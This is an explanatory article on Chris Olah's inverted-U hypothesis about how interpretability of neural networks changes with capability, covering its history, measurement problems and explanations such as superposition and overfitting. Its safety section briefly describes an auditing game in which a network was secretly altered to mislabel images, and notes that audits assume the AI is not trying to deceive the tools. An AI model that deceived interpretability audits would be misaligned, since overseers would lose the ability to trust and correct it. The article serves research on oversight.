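# The inverted-U hypothesis: how interpretability might change as AI models grow more capable

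## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The inverted-U hypothesis is the conjecture that as neural networks grow more capable, their inner workings become easier for people to understand, then harder again past human level. The name refers to the shape of a graph of ease of understanding against capability. On this view, weak networks are hard to understand because their categories are muddled. Stronger networks are easier because their categories come to resemble the ones people use. Networks beyond human level still have sharp categories, but they are harder to understand because people don't share those categories.

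The idea comes from Chris Olah, a researcher who has spent most of his career on interpretability. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an AI company Olah co-founded, recalls that the conventional wisdom for decades was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". He counts Olah among the first to try to understand them systematically. Olah sketched the curve for a talk in about 2017. It became widely known on 1 November 2019, when the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented that he thought it was pretty accurate.

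### What there is to understand

A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic. It consists of units, also called neurons, which sit in layers. In a typical image network each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

activity = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

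A training program sets the network's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The program shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting function works, but there is no documentation of how it works.

Much of Olah's early evidence comes from one such function, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Its individual units often respond to things that people can name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in an early layer that respond to curves of one particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Later layers have units for floppy ears, wheels and dog heads. A property of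 the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature, and later features build on earlier ones. For example, one unit responds to cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image with windows at the top.

Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that a "curve detector" really detects curves. They adjusted an image step by step to make the unit as active as possible, and got curves. They collected the photographs that activated it most strongly, and they tested it on artificial curves of known angle and bend. They rotated pictures and watched one unit's activity fall as that of the unit for the next orientation rose. The other three lines of evidence concern the weights. The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves, and the outgoing ones lead to units for circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a detector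 by hand, based on their understanding of how it should work, and the copy behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a wrong explanation of the unit would probably have produced a copy that failed.

Not every unit responds to a single feature. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and no one has found what these have in common. The network also has a clean car unit in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it happens because it saves units, since the same few can represent both cars and dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. A feature can therefore be a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many units, rather than a single unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)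 remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if each unit matched one feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, as in an ideal classifier, but real networks fall well short of this.

Interpretability is how well people can understand what a network computes inside. Olah's kind is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program.

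In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah pointed out that the easy way to define a "feature" is as a meaningful property of the input that somebody can put into words. He found this unsatisfactory because it rules out any feature that people do not understand. He preferred to define features as whatever independent parts a network's activity decomposes into, though he admitted that this is fuzzier. The inverted-U hypothesis needs the fuzzier definition, because under the easy one a superhuman network full of strange concepts would have no features for people to fail to understand.

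### The curve from left to right

The graph in Hubinger's post has model strength on the horizontal axis and interpretability on the vertical axis. It is a sketch, not a plot of measurements.

Models such as linear regression are at the far left of the curve. They are highly interpretable, although they have little structure to interpret. A linear regression might predict the price of a house as a fixed amount, plus an amount per square metre and an amount per bedroom. Each coefficient means the same thing whatever the other inputs are, so anyone can understand the model by reading its equation.

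Interpretability then falls as models become somewhat stronger. Hubinger reports Olah's theory that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only approximate the correct ones. Suppose a small network has to recognise dogs but cannot represent a dog's shape. It might instead use a blend of fur texture, grass in the background and something collar-like at the right height. This blend works often enough to survive training, but a person examining it would find no short description, because the category it picks out is not "dog" or anything else with clear boundaries. This part of the graph became known as the valley of confused abstractions.

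Under the hypothesis, interpretability improves again as models get stronger still. Hubinger's example is that Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. The proposed explanation is that a network with enough capacity can represent the real concept, which is simpler to describe than the makeshift one used before. Olah expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached roughly human-level performance.

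He expected interpretability to fall beyond that point. The models' concepts would stay crisp, with clean boundaries and, in principle, short accurate descriptions, but they would become less like human ones. In the comments, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, belonged on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate wildly without studying it. He supposed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. On the downward slope, he expected abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them, but to take more and more work to grasp.

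Work on image models offers a mild precedent for this. Early layers of InceptionV1 contain units that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such a feature and were confused by it at first, but they found it simple once they had worked it out. People studying a network can therefore learn a concept that is foreign to them, and interpretability may decline only gradually as long as most of the new concepts are of this sort.

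So the full curve starts high, drops, climbs, and drops again. The phrase "inverted U", which Hubinger's post never uses, fits only the part from the valley onwards and leaves out the high point at the far left. It is worth keeping that point in mind. Someone who finds a tiny network easy to read has not necessarily refuted the valley, since the network may just be too simple to have entered it. (This does make the hypothesis harder to refute, unless somebody says in advance where the valley begins.)

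### Why it mattered for AI safety

Hubinger was writing for people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He listed four ways Olah thought interpretability could help make AGI safe. The first and most important was auditing, in which developers inspect a trained system before releasing it, and discard it and try again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI practised auditing with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Interpretability could also help developers design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, and judge a model in training by how it reached its answer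 as well as by the answer. The remaining use, which Olah called microscope AI, was to train a model on data about the world and then examine what it had learned, without ever letting it act.

All of these require that somebody can read the model, and the curve is a guess about when that will be possible. Hubinger concluded that if the graph is roughly right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, "though perhaps not for very far past AGI." This is fairly good news for safety researchers, and it was unusual at the time. Hubinger said that one of Olah's biggest differences from others in the field was his belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all. On Olah's curve, some of the difficulty that researchers had with the networks of the 2010s came from the networks performing poorly, and would go away as networks improved. Someone who extrapolated from the valley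 would instead expect networks to become more opaque as they grew.

How reassuring the hypothesis is depends on what happens after AI reaches human level. If capability moves through that level gradually, interpretability tools that work up to it and somewhat beyond would cover a good part of the dangerous period. If capability jumps, the stage when models are readable could pass before anyone had made much use of it. Hubinger thought the decline in interpretability might disappear if the overseer reading the model were stronger than an unaided person. He also noted that auditing works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition unrelated to the curve.

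### Reading a network as code

According to Hubinger, Olah compared understanding a whole neural network to decompiling a program. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions that few people can follow, and a reverse engineer tries to turn those instructions back into something readable. Olah thought the same could work for neural networks. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, and people could understand it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

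In the comments on Hubinger's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code behaves identically to the network or only that it captures the important parts. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, replied with a working definition that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy. This permits rounding the weights and deleting those that make no difference, but not a simplified approximation of the network, which was accepted in much other interpretability research.

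Olah developed the comparison between neural networks and computer programs in his 2022 note. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, the activity of its units to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. The comparison explains why he thought reverse engineering a network was possible. InceptionV1 takes in about 150,000 numbers per image. Even if each number could only be on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 150,000 possible images, so nobody can learn what the network does by trying every input. Ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to try, but programmers can understand it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. The largest language models of 2022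 had hundreds of billions of weights, and Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

The analogy also makes clearer what the curve describes. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, so the central job is to work out what the variables are. In a network from the valley, a variable would hold a jumble that has no good name, while in one from the far right it would hold one definite thing that the reader has no concept for. Length is a separate difficulty, because a network with crisp, human concepts could still be the size of an operating system. Olah's estimate of the labour seems to have gone up over time. In a later comment, Olah guessed that understanding even small networks is comparable to reverse engineering a compiled Linux kernel while knowing nothing about operating systems.

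### How seriously Olah took it

The evidence in 2019 was thin. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher who later reviewed Hubinger's post for the forum, noted that its only argument for readable human-level AI was that better image classifiers seem to have more human-like concepts. He did not find this strong, since at that point hardly anyone had worked out how networks construct those concepts. His deeper objection was that people have concepts that are easy for people to understand, yet neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. The rise in the curve requires both that networks acquire crisp, familiar concepts as they approach human level and that people can find those concepts in the weights, and the first does not guarantee the second.

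Olah based his own optimism largely on past progress. He granted in the same comments that his approach might stall on models that were very large, or that handled language or planning. But he said that in 2013 nobody had expected researchers to make as much progress on vision models as they did.

Three years later, Olah was more cautious about the graph. On 5 December 2022, a forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* (2022), asked whether the curve held for language models. Olah replied sometime before 3 May 2023, when another comment linked to his reply. "I think people shouldn't take this graph too seriously!" he wrote. He thought he had made it for a talk in about 2017, and even then he had meant it as a vague intuition that might or might not be true.

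He still thought there was some trend behind it, in which models first get harder to understand and then easier, and he listed examples. The simplest was a model with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset. It is easy to understand because each digit has its own set of weights, one per pixel. A model with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks (the type that scans an image patch by patch) trained on MNIST, or on the small photographs of the CIFAR collection, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few units that make sense to a person, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

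Olah called these observations qualitative, "not rigorous" and "not systematic". The networks in the list get bigger as the data go from digits to a million varied photographs, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate. Olah recognized this problem and offered several explanations besides the original one about confused concepts, including that the whole pattern might be specific to vision models. The list gives some support to the valley and the rise, in one kind of network. It stops at InceptionV1, so it gives no support to the decline, for which Olah had only his guess about AlphaGo Zero.

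## What the two axes could measure

Olah's graph has no units on either axis. "Interpretability" could stand for at least five quantities, and "model strength" for about as many. The same set of models can produce a rising or a falling curve, depending on which quantities are plotted.

### Candidates for the vertical axis

One reading is that people understand a network if they can predict what it will do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding more or less in these terms, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal with it. Researchers often apply this to a single unit. They show people inputs that activate the unit strongly, then ask about new inputs. (Studies of language models often use another AI in place of the people.) Barez, Wu and colleagues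 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the measure as a subtraction:

usefulness of an explanation = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction corrects for guessing. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured guessing in a common version of the task, where participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could still rule out things the unit was clearly not about. In an earlier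 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. After subtracting each network's guessing level, ViT-B/32 scores higher, at about 27 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

Researchers can also test whether familiar concepts are present in a network by training a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen concept off the network's internal activity. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compiled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answers to each. The method is easy to repeat across many models, but Gao and colleagues considered its strong assumptions about which features are natural a major limitation. Probes can test whether human concepts appear as a model improves and whether they later fade, and researchers have used them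 this way on chess networks. But they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, so they cannot detect alien ones. A successful probe also shows only that the information is available. The network may not use it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Neither of these gives much idea of how much of the whole network people have accounted for. To estimate that share, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. They replace the real activity at one layer with the rewritten version and see how much worse the network performs. Barez and colleagues give the usual formula, which rearranges to:

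share recovered = (loss with the layer's activity wiped out − loss with the rewritten activity) / (loss with the activity wiped out − original loss)

Loss here is the network's prediction error, so a result of 1 means that the rewriting didn't increase it. Gao and colleagues built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and it scored 98.2% on a measure of this kind. They didn't think the number meant much, because wiping out a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They preferred to measure how much computing it would take to train a new model to the loss GPT-4 had with the reconstruction in place. It would take 10% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

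Some made-up numbers show how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact network, 12 with the layer wiped out, and 2.2 with the rewritten activity. The share recovered is 9.8 out of 10, or 98%. But loss falls slowly late in training, so the last 0.2 could easily have taken nine tenths of the computing.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, Bushnaq guessed that most sparse autoencoders would recover between 0.01 and 0.1 of the original model's performance on the stricter measure, or less. He added that a good score needn't mean the tool has found anything real, since listing the value of every unit would reconstruct a layer perfectly. A good average score can also be misleading. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of circuits, the sub-networks that researchers pick out to explain how a model does one task. It found that a circuit could match the model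 well on average over the task but badly on individual examples.

The last candidate is effort, meaning how long a complete explanation would be or how much work it would take. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) compares interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest full description of a model. This is easy to apply within one simple type of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) counts the non-zero coefficients in linear models and the branching points and endpoints in decision trees, but does not compare the two types directly. With neural networks, researchers must also choose what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activity, of its weights and of its computation. People ultimately want to understand the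 computation, and a short description of the weights is only a proxy for that.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the model's structure, which depends only on the model, and the length needed to match the model's parts to human concepts. If Olah is right, a network in the valley should need a long structural description, because it uses many rough rules where one good one would do. A network past the peak could have a compact structure whose parts take a long description to match to anything people know. The two explanations might be equally long, so total length alone would not distinguish the networks.

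Effort also grows with model size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. If the axis measures effort, interpretability may look steadily worse as models get stronger, even if all their concepts are crisp and familiar.

### Share and amount

The share of a network that people understand can fall while the amount they understand rises. The figures below are invented and assume that someone can count a model's skills.

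| Model | Skills | Understood | Share understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Large | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 |

Two people who agree about every fact in the table will report opposite trends in interpretability as models grow if one plots the share, which collapses, and the other plots the amount, which improves elevenfold.

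*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reported that very small language models had turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, which seemed to contradict the valley. One commenter suggested that the curve might come back if the vertical axis were "total interpretable capabilities". People can understand nearly everything a tiny model does, but it does very little, so the amount they understand might still have a valley and then a peak at higher capability. A reply added that the fraction of a model's capabilities that people understand could keep shrinking while the number they understand goes up, and then perhaps back down.

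The amounts in the table only go up, so they show neither a valley nor a decline. A valley would require people to understand fewer than nine of the medium model's skills, which is fewer than they understand in a model a tenth as capable. A decline would require them to understand fewer than 100 skills in a fourth model that had 10,000. That could happen if alien concepts replaced the human ones. If the model kept its human concepts and added alien ones, the share would fall but the amount would not. The amount is therefore the more demanding test of the decline, and a falling share is weak evidence for it.

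Which column matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour cares most about the 900 skills nobody understands, since any of them could produce it. For microscope AI, the large model is far more useful because it has 100 readable skills, while the small one has nine.

Nobody can really count skills, because there is no agreed way of saying where one stops and the next begins. The training-compute yardstick of Gao and colleagues is a possible substitute. A tenth of the computing that went into GPT-4 is far more than all of the computing that went into GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. By that yardstick the GPT-4 dictionary preserves more capability than a perfect account of GPT-2 would, while leaving most of GPT-4 out. (Preserving a layer's activity is still some way short of explaining it, so this is an upper bound at best.)

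### Candidates for the horizontal axis

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is the easiest measure to put on the horizontal axis but probably the worst. InceptionV1 is deeper, more accurate and, in Olah's experience, easier to interpret than AlexNet, yet it has roughly a tenth as many parameters. A plot against parameter count would therefore show interpretability falling in his best-known example of it rising with capability.

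The amount of training data and the length of training have a different weakness. Increasing either usually makes a network better, but a network can also train until it memorises its examples. Olah listed this overfitting as a possible reason why some models are hard to interpret. A model can therefore move right on a training-time axis without getting any better at handling new inputs. Total training compute, which combines the size of the model with the amount of data, is a reasonable way to order models that share a design, but it is of little use for comparing models with different designs.

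A test score is closer to what Olah meant by strength. But the hypothesis puts its peak at human level, and where human level falls on the axis depends heavily on the test. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people are worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, at guessing the next word or word fragment of a web page, even after an hour or two of practice. People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did, because coherent writing takes only one reasonable continuation, while next-word prediction rewards weighing all the plausible ones. GPT-2 was therefore already past human level on the task it was trained for, although the forum post on the valley had pictured models of its strength near the valley's bottom.

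The mismatch extends beyond this one model. Sharkey and colleagues mention networks that predict the structure of proteins, which people cannot do unaided. They also mention experiments from 2023 in which leading models struggled with tasks a four-year-old could manage, such as working out what unfamiliar objects do. A model that is superhuman in one domain and weak in another has a separate position on Olah's axis for each domain.

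If the hypothesis is about concepts, it should apply to each domain separately, so that one network could have alien concepts for proteins, familiar ones for grammar and confused ones for physical objects. An average over the whole network could then hide the curve. Suppose interpretability peaks at human level in each of ten domains, but a family of models reaches that level at a different model size in each. The average might then look almost flat. A flat result for a general-purpose model is therefore poor evidence against the hypothesis, and a peak in its average would be hard to explain.

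Measuring skill in one domain, relative to people, avoids most of these problems. Chess ratings, for example, put beginners, champions and programs on one scale. But a result about chess may not carry over to other domains.

### When the tools improve

How well people understand a network depends on their tools as well as on the network, and the graph has no axis for tools. Changing the tools can make a large difference even when the network stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported higher interpretability scores for dictionary features than for the alternatives it tested on a language model with 70 million parameters. On the small GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that their quality measures generally improved as they enlarged the dictionary.

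A chart of how well researchers understood the leading model of each year would mix changes in the models with changes in the methods used to study them. The curve could rise even if each new model were harder to interpret than the last, as long as the tools improved faster. It could also fall if researchers kept applying a method designed for older networks.

Using the same tool on every model does not guarantee a neutral comparison. Larger models need larger dictionaries, so a dictionary of fixed size will make them look worse. If the dictionary grows with the model, the scores don't account for the extra effort, and they may rise for reasons unrelated to the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models of between 70 million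 and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. An AI described a sample of the features, and the researchers scored how well each description identified the text that activated its feature. In many settings the randomised copies scored about as well as the real models, and the scores rose with size in both. The researchers suspected that the larger dictionaries held more specific features, which are easier to recognise.

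So networks that have learned nothing can produce a convincing rise in scores. The best protection is to score a randomised copy of every model and to test each model with several sizes of dictionary, so that readers can see how large a dictionary a given score required.

### What would count for and against the curve

Evidence for the valley would be a family of models in which the middling ones are harder to read than both the simplest and the strongest. If interpretability only falls from the simplest model onwards, there is no valley. Researchers also have to specify in advance where the valley starts. To support Olah's explanation, they would also have to show that the concepts in the middling models really are muddled, since clean concepts stored in superposition would give low scores too.

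To support the rising half of the inverted U, the per-unit score or the share of the model understood should increase as skill approaches human level, and by more than in randomised copies. An increase in the total amount understood is not enough evidence, since stronger models contain more to understand. Flat or falling scores over this range would count against the rise.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, have published an experiment close to the kind needed. They tracked four fixed measures in language models across a thousandfold range of training compute, and all four improved. But these models make their predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, and the training directly encouraged every measured property except whether the words most closely tied to each concept matched its label. The experiment is good evidence that developers can build models that get easier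 to interpret as they grow. It doesn't show whether ordinary models do so without being designed to, and the amount of training compute doesn't indicate when a model reaches human level.

Olah expects an inverted U because he thinks concepts are easiest to read when they resemble ours, and the position of the peak tests that explanation. If interpretability peaked far below or far above human skill, the curve would still be an inverted U, but the result would undercut his reason for expecting one.

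For the predicted decline to be real, interpretability scores would have to fall once models pass human level, while the models' concepts stay crisp. One sign would be units whose behaviour follows a short, accurate rule that people fail to recognise. If the rules get longer, the problem is mostly complexity rather than alienness. If people do well once they are taught the rule, the concept was alien but learnable, and the decline reflects the effort of learning it. Scores that hold steady or keep rising well beyond human level would count against any decline.

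At a minimum, a test of the inverted U needs one fixed measure, one model family and points on both sides of human level. It also needs enough models to make a hump unlikely by chance. If the scores were pure noise, three models would show a hump one time in three, because the middle model in capability is as likely as either of the others to score highest. An unbroken rise followed by an unbroken fall would appear about one time in nine with five models, and about one time in eighty with seven.

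## Why weak models might have confused concepts

Olah originally expected a valley because of an argument about capacity, meaning the range of functions that a network of a given size and design can express. He later listed several other possible causes of the same pattern. Only some of the explanations imply that networks will become easier to interpret as they get stronger.

### The capacity argument

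A network that cannot express the concept it needs combines rough cues instead, like the fur, grass and collar used in place of the concept of a dog. Training rewards the combination because it reduces error. The combination takes longer to describe than the concept would, because a description has to cover each cue, its weight and the cases where other cues cancel it. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah called the result "a mixture of bad heuristics" and said it was much more complicated than the right answer.

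For example, suppose a network has to tell whether a point lies inside a circle, but can only draw straight lines. A circle takes three numbers to describe: two for the centre and one for the radius. A line takes two. Three lines therefore take six numbers, and the largest triangle they can form inside the circle covers 41% of its area. Twelve lines take 24 numbers and cover 95%. A hundred lines take 200 numbers and cover more than 99.9%. A network that could draw curves would need only three numbers and would make no error.

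In this example, the description gets longer as the network improves, then suddenly becomes short once the network gains the right kind of function. This explains the valley in interpretability. It also explains why the weakest models are easier to interpret, since a triangle is a poor approximation of a circle but is easy to read. The example also suggests that capacity can't just mean size, because adding more lines makes the network harder to interpret and only curves make it easier again. That may be why InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet despite having far fewer parameters.

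The argument assumes that training will find the circle once the network can represent one, but it might not. If a hundred lines already get 99.9% of the area right, little error is left to push the network towards a neater solution.

Olah's informal progression of image models, from digit classifiers to InceptionV1, loosely fits the argument. The classifier with no hidden layer has 784 weights for each digit, which anyone can print as a picture, but it can't represent a concept like "a closed loop, wherever it appears". Adding one hidden layer produces units that each depend on every pixel and contribute to all ten digits, which may be why Olah found that model so hard to understand. Convolutional networks apply the same small detector across the whole image, so they can represent an edge or a curve anywhere in it. AlexNet and then InceptionV1 stack more of these layers.

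So each step up adds a new kind of function, as the argument requires. But size and data change too, so Olah's other explanations remain possible.

### Overfitting

Olah suggested that ImageNet models might be easier to interpret because ImageNet is a harder dataset, so models overfit it (memorise the training examples) less severely. If so, changing only a network's training data should affect how easy it is to interpret. Under the capacity argument, this change should make no difference, since the network can express the same functions either way.

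Olah linked to a paper in which overfitting seemed to make features less interpretable. This was probably *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of networks that play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could change how many levels a network trained on without changing its design. They tried seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks for each. They extracted eight features from the third of each network's five convolutional layers. Two researchers then scored how interpretable the features were, without seeing how many levels the network had trained on. The table averages the results over both networks and both researchers.

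| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, but those with few training levels had largely memorised them. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have learned how many steps remained until the end of each level by attending to irrelevant objects in the background. This is a confused concept, even though the network had the capacity for better ones.

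(The drop from 20% to 13% at the top of the table looks like a miniature valley, but one researcher's score of 52.5% for one network is responsible for it. The other three scores at 100 levels average 9%.)

The features in the well-trained networks seem to be real. When the researchers edited the weights of one network to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited network lost 32% of levels to invisible buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways of detecting visible ones that the researchers had not found.

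The scores are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. They were subjective, the researchers could partly guess the number of levels from other clues, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the results primarily illustrative. Even so, the difference between 14% and 84% is large, and capacity cannot account for it.

The researchers proposed that interpretable features tend to arise when the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, and the only layer with readable features was the one that located objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular patterns of colour. Randomising the artwork as well did not make the network's visual features clearer. The researchers thought this was because CoinRun doesn't require much visual skill, so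 the network could still rely on shortcuts.

Overfitting can also damage readable parts of language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly fresh text plus a small portion that they repeated many times. The repetition disproportionately harmed induction heads, one of the clearest algorithms researchers have found in language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

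The effect was also worst at intermediate sizes. When a tenth of the training text came from passages repeated 1,220 times, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that there is a middle range in which a model can just about memorise the repeated text, but must use much of its capacity to do so. They measured performance rather than interpretability, but the result shows how overfitting alone could give mid-sized models the most confused concepts.

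### Superposition

Superposition can make a network look confused even if all its concepts are clean. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a network small enough to draw. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise somewhere between 0 and 1. The network uses a table of weights W to squeeze the list into a shorter list h, and then tries to restore the original:

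h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

If h has two numbers, each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the network reads a feature by measuring how far h extends along that feature's arrow. The network had five features to store. When the features were active most of the time, it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% absence, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

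Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and the arrows have length 1, the five readings going round the pentagon are:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

These are the cosines of the angles between the arrows (cos 72° is about 0.31). The max(0, …) step turns the negative readings into zeros, so they cause no error. The two readings of 0.31 are false signals from absent features. The network can suppress them by making b slightly negative, and can lengthen its arrows to offset the amount b subtracts from the true reading.

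This breaks down when features are active at the same time. If the first and third features are both active with a value of 1, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The highest reading is for the second feature, which is absent. The network can tolerate such errors only because they are rare. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five will be active together on about 2% of inputs.

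Suppose someone tries to understand this network by examining the two units in its middle layer one at a time. If the first arrow points along one of them, that unit's activity goes up for three of the features and down for the other two, and nobody would find a sensible name for it. Yet the network has five crisp features, and someone who knew the arrows' directions could read all of them. Superposition therefore predicts that the right tool will find clean concepts in a network whose units look muddled, while the capacity argument predicts that there are none to find. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at such a tool.

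Superposition also predicts that networks will mix features more when they are rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that the share of InceptionV1's units that respond to unrelated things increases in later layers. Later features are presumably rarer, since fewer pictures contain floppy ears than contain edges. The capacity argument might suggest the opposite, because later layers have more computation behind them and should be better able to express the true concept. Olah thought superposition was the main cause of this mixing in language models, whose features seem to be much rarer than those of vision models.

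### Whether a wider network helps

If superposition is the cause, stronger networks will be easier to interpret only if they use their extra dimensions to spread features out. A network with five dimensions can give each of five features its own dimension, but a photograph or a web page could have an enormous number of features worth storing. Elhage and colleagues, working with 400 features and 30 dimensions, found that doubling the dimensions just doubled the number of features the network learned, so each dimension was as crowded as before. They left open whether superposition in real networks would disappear, stay constant or increase with scale.

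A later theory paper, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), suggests that networks have a critical width, roughly proportional to the number of active features. A network below this width represents only some of the features, and its loss depends only weakly on width. A network above it represents all of them, and its loss falls in inverse proportion to width.

Language models might be past this point. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that loss also fell in inverse proportion to width in a toy model whose features overlap heavily. It compared this with openly available language models, where loss was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91, close to the power of 1 in an exact inverse relation. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the supporting measurements come from the part of the model that produces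 the output words. They don't establish why loss falls in the rest of the network.

Widening a network reduces interference between its features well before it makes single units readable, so even if language models are past the turning point, their units may still be hard to read. In a space of a thousand dimensions, two arrows chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, so features interfere with each other much less. But as long as the network stores more features than it has units, most units will still take part in many features.

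### Interactions, and the peculiarities of vision

Overfitting may itself cause superposition. A feature that detects one memorised example is almost never active, and rarely active features interfere least when stored on top of one another. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy network, again with two dimensions in the middle, on varying numbers of examples with 10,000 features. With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves, evenly spaced around a circle, and its feature arrows had no clear pattern. With many examples, it stored five general features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

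Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that his networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared in the training data about ten times. The switch depended on the data, and the networks' capacity stayed the same throughout.

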